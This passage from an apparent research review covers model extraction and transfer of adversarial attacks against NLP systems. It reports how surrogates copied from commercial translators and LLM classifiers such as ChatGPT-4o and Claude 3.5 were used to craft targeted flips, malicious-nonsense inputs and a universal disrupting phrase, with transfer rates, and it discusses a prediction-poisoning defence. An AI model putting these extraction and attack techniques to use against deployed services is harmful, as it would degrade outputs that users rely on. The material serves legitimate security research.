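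Differences in how models split text may matter a good deal. Yuan and colleagues compared pairs of independently trained models that differed in one respect, and measured how far transfer fell below the rate between two models that differed only in their random start. With one attack, changing from words to characters or another way of splitting text lowered transfer by about 29 percentage points. A different architecture lowered it by 15 to 20 points, different word embeddings by 9 to 11, and a different number of layers by 5 to 7. The order was the same with a second attack, but the largest reduction was only 5 points, so the benefit of a match again depends on the attack. He and colleagues' attack might be particularly sensitive to a mismatch in how text is split, because typing errors break words into unfamiliar pieces that depend on the model's vocabulary.

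Fidelity and accuracy can also be highest with different pretrained models. In *MeaeQ* (2023), surrogates built on BERT agreed with the victim more often than those built on RoBERTa, but the RoBERTa surrogates were more accurate. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji, 2026) compared many surrogates of the same victim on language and other tasks, and found that surrogates with similar fidelity could differ considerably in fairness and in their individual predictions. The paper didn't report adversarial transfer.

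### Imitating translation systems

A translation system has no fixed set of labels, so researchers compare whole sentences, usually with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference. A copy's BLEU score against human translations corresponds roughly to accuracy, and its score against the victim's translations to fidelity. The systems that Wallace and colleagues copied return only the translation, without probabilities.

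In a controlled test, the victim model translated German into English using a Transformer, the type of network BERT also uses, and scored 34.6 when its output was compared with human translations. "Different queries" in the table means three times as many sentences, taken from European Parliament proceedings instead of the victim's training data.

| Surrogate | BLEU, human translations | BLEU, victim's translations |
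|---|---|---|
| Same design and queries | 34.4 | 69.7 |
| Different queries | 33.9 | 67.7 |
| Convolutional network | 34.2 | 66.2 |
| Convolutional, different queries | 33.8 | 63.2 |

All four surrogates translated nearly as well as the victim. But two Transformers trained on the same data from different random starts scored 62.1 against each other, though neither copied the other. A surrogate that differed from the victim in both architecture and queries was therefore hardly closer to it than an independently trained model. Wallace and colleagues didn't measure transfer for the mismatched surrogates, so it isn't known whether attacks built on them would also have lost most of the benefit of copying.

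The researchers then imitated three commercial English-to-German systems, using about 4.5 million sentences, and attacked them with two kinds of adversarial input. A targeted flip changes a few tokens so that one word of the translation becomes its opposite. The attacker may not insert the opposite word, because then the new translation would be correct. Malicious nonsense turns an offensive sentence into gibberish while keeping its translation the same. The transfer rates, from April 2020, count only inputs that worked on the surrogate.

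| Service | Service's BLEU | Surrogate's BLEU | BLEU between them | Transfer, flips | Transfer, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 32.0 | 31.5 | 65.6 | 22.0% | 17.5% |
| Bing | 32.9 | 32.4 | 67.7 | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| Systran | 27.8 | 27.6 | 69.0 | 23.0% | 11.0% |

The attacks worked on the surrogates 77–91% of the time, so most failures were attacks that worked on the surrogate but not on the service. Attacks didn't transfer more often when the surrogate agreed more closely with the service, and for nonsense attacks, transfer consistently fell as agreement rose. With three services and 200 test sentences, this is weak evidence against a link between agreement and transfer.

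Wallace and colleagues also ran a control that He and colleagues did not. They trained a network of the same design on the same English sentences, but with human translations instead of Google's. Attacks made on this network transferred to Google 8.8% of the time, about half as often as those made on the stolen surrogate. Only the source of the translations differed, so this is good evidence that extraction itself improved transfer. The gain was perhaps 9 percentage points, if the comparison is with the nonsense attack.

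The gap was larger in the German-to-English test. Nonsense attacks from a stolen surrogate transferred 38% of the time, compared with 11.5% between two models trained on separate halves of the data. Wallace and colleagues call the second figure a very rough baseline because those models were trained on less data and shared no training sentences.

Their defence, a version of prediction poisoning, gives a more direct test of fidelity. The victim generates 100 alternative translations, discards those too far from its original answer, and returns the most misleading of the rest. The strictest of three settings reduced BLEU between surrogate and victim from 69.7 to 63.9 and transfer from 38% to 32.5%. The most permissive reduced them to 53.5 and 27.0%. Fidelity and transfer fell together while the architecture and source sentences stayed the same, which supports the argument that fidelity affects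 transfer. But the defence also distorts what the surrogate learns in ways BLEU may not capture, so lower fidelity may not be the cause of the drop in transfer.

The strongest attacks disrupt translation much more than random changes do. For one service, Wallace and colleagues found a short phrase that disrupted the translation of almost any sentence it followed. Translations made with the phrase added scored 5.5 BLEU against the original translations, while adding the same number of random tokens gave scores of about 59 and 62.

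### Classifiers built on large language models

A company can now make a classifier by giving a large language model a list of labels and asking it to choose one. Such a victim sometimes answers with a label that isn't on the list, such as "Happy" when the list has only "Joy". In *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) handle this by training the surrogate on broader categories. They query the victim with 50 texts, convert each text and the victim's answer into embeddings, and group these into clusters. The surrogate learns to predict the cluster, and the attack moves a text towards the cluster furthest from its meaning.

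They report success rates above 40% on several language models, with a maximum of 50.81%, using one query per text. Their stated goal is to change the victim's label in any way, so a change from "Joy" to "Happy" would seem to count unless they merged such labels. The surrogate never learns the victim's labels as such, so fidelity in the usual sense can't explain its success.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-task Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Model with Few-shot Queries*, use a similar method with 100 queries and only two clusters, and describe it as an attack that doesn't mimic the victim. They generate candidates with several published attacks and keep the one that fools the most surrogates. The table compares this method with deleting the last letter from a random 40% of the words, which needs no queries. The victims, both released in 2024, had to classify emotions or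 film reviews and translate the same text.

| Victim and dataset | Random deletion | Surrogate attack |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, emotions | 14.20% | 32.05% |
| ChatGPT-4o, film reviews | 15.33% | 38.63% |
| Claude 3.5, emotions | 17.65% | 36.80% |
| Claude 3.5, film reviews | 16.27% | 37.12% |

The attack succeeded about twice as often as random deletion, so the surrogate seems to have helped identify which words to change. But what it learned may not have come from the victim. A pretrained model produced the embeddings, and clustering the texts by those embeddings might have separated happy ones from sad ones just as well. A surrogate trained on those clusters instead of the victim's answers would be the right control.

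The attacker in *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) works without queries, training a surrogate on public labelled data and sending the resulting adversarial examples to language-model classifiers. The paper reports that its conclusions also held for two other surrogate designs, but its inputs are network traffic measurements rather than prose.
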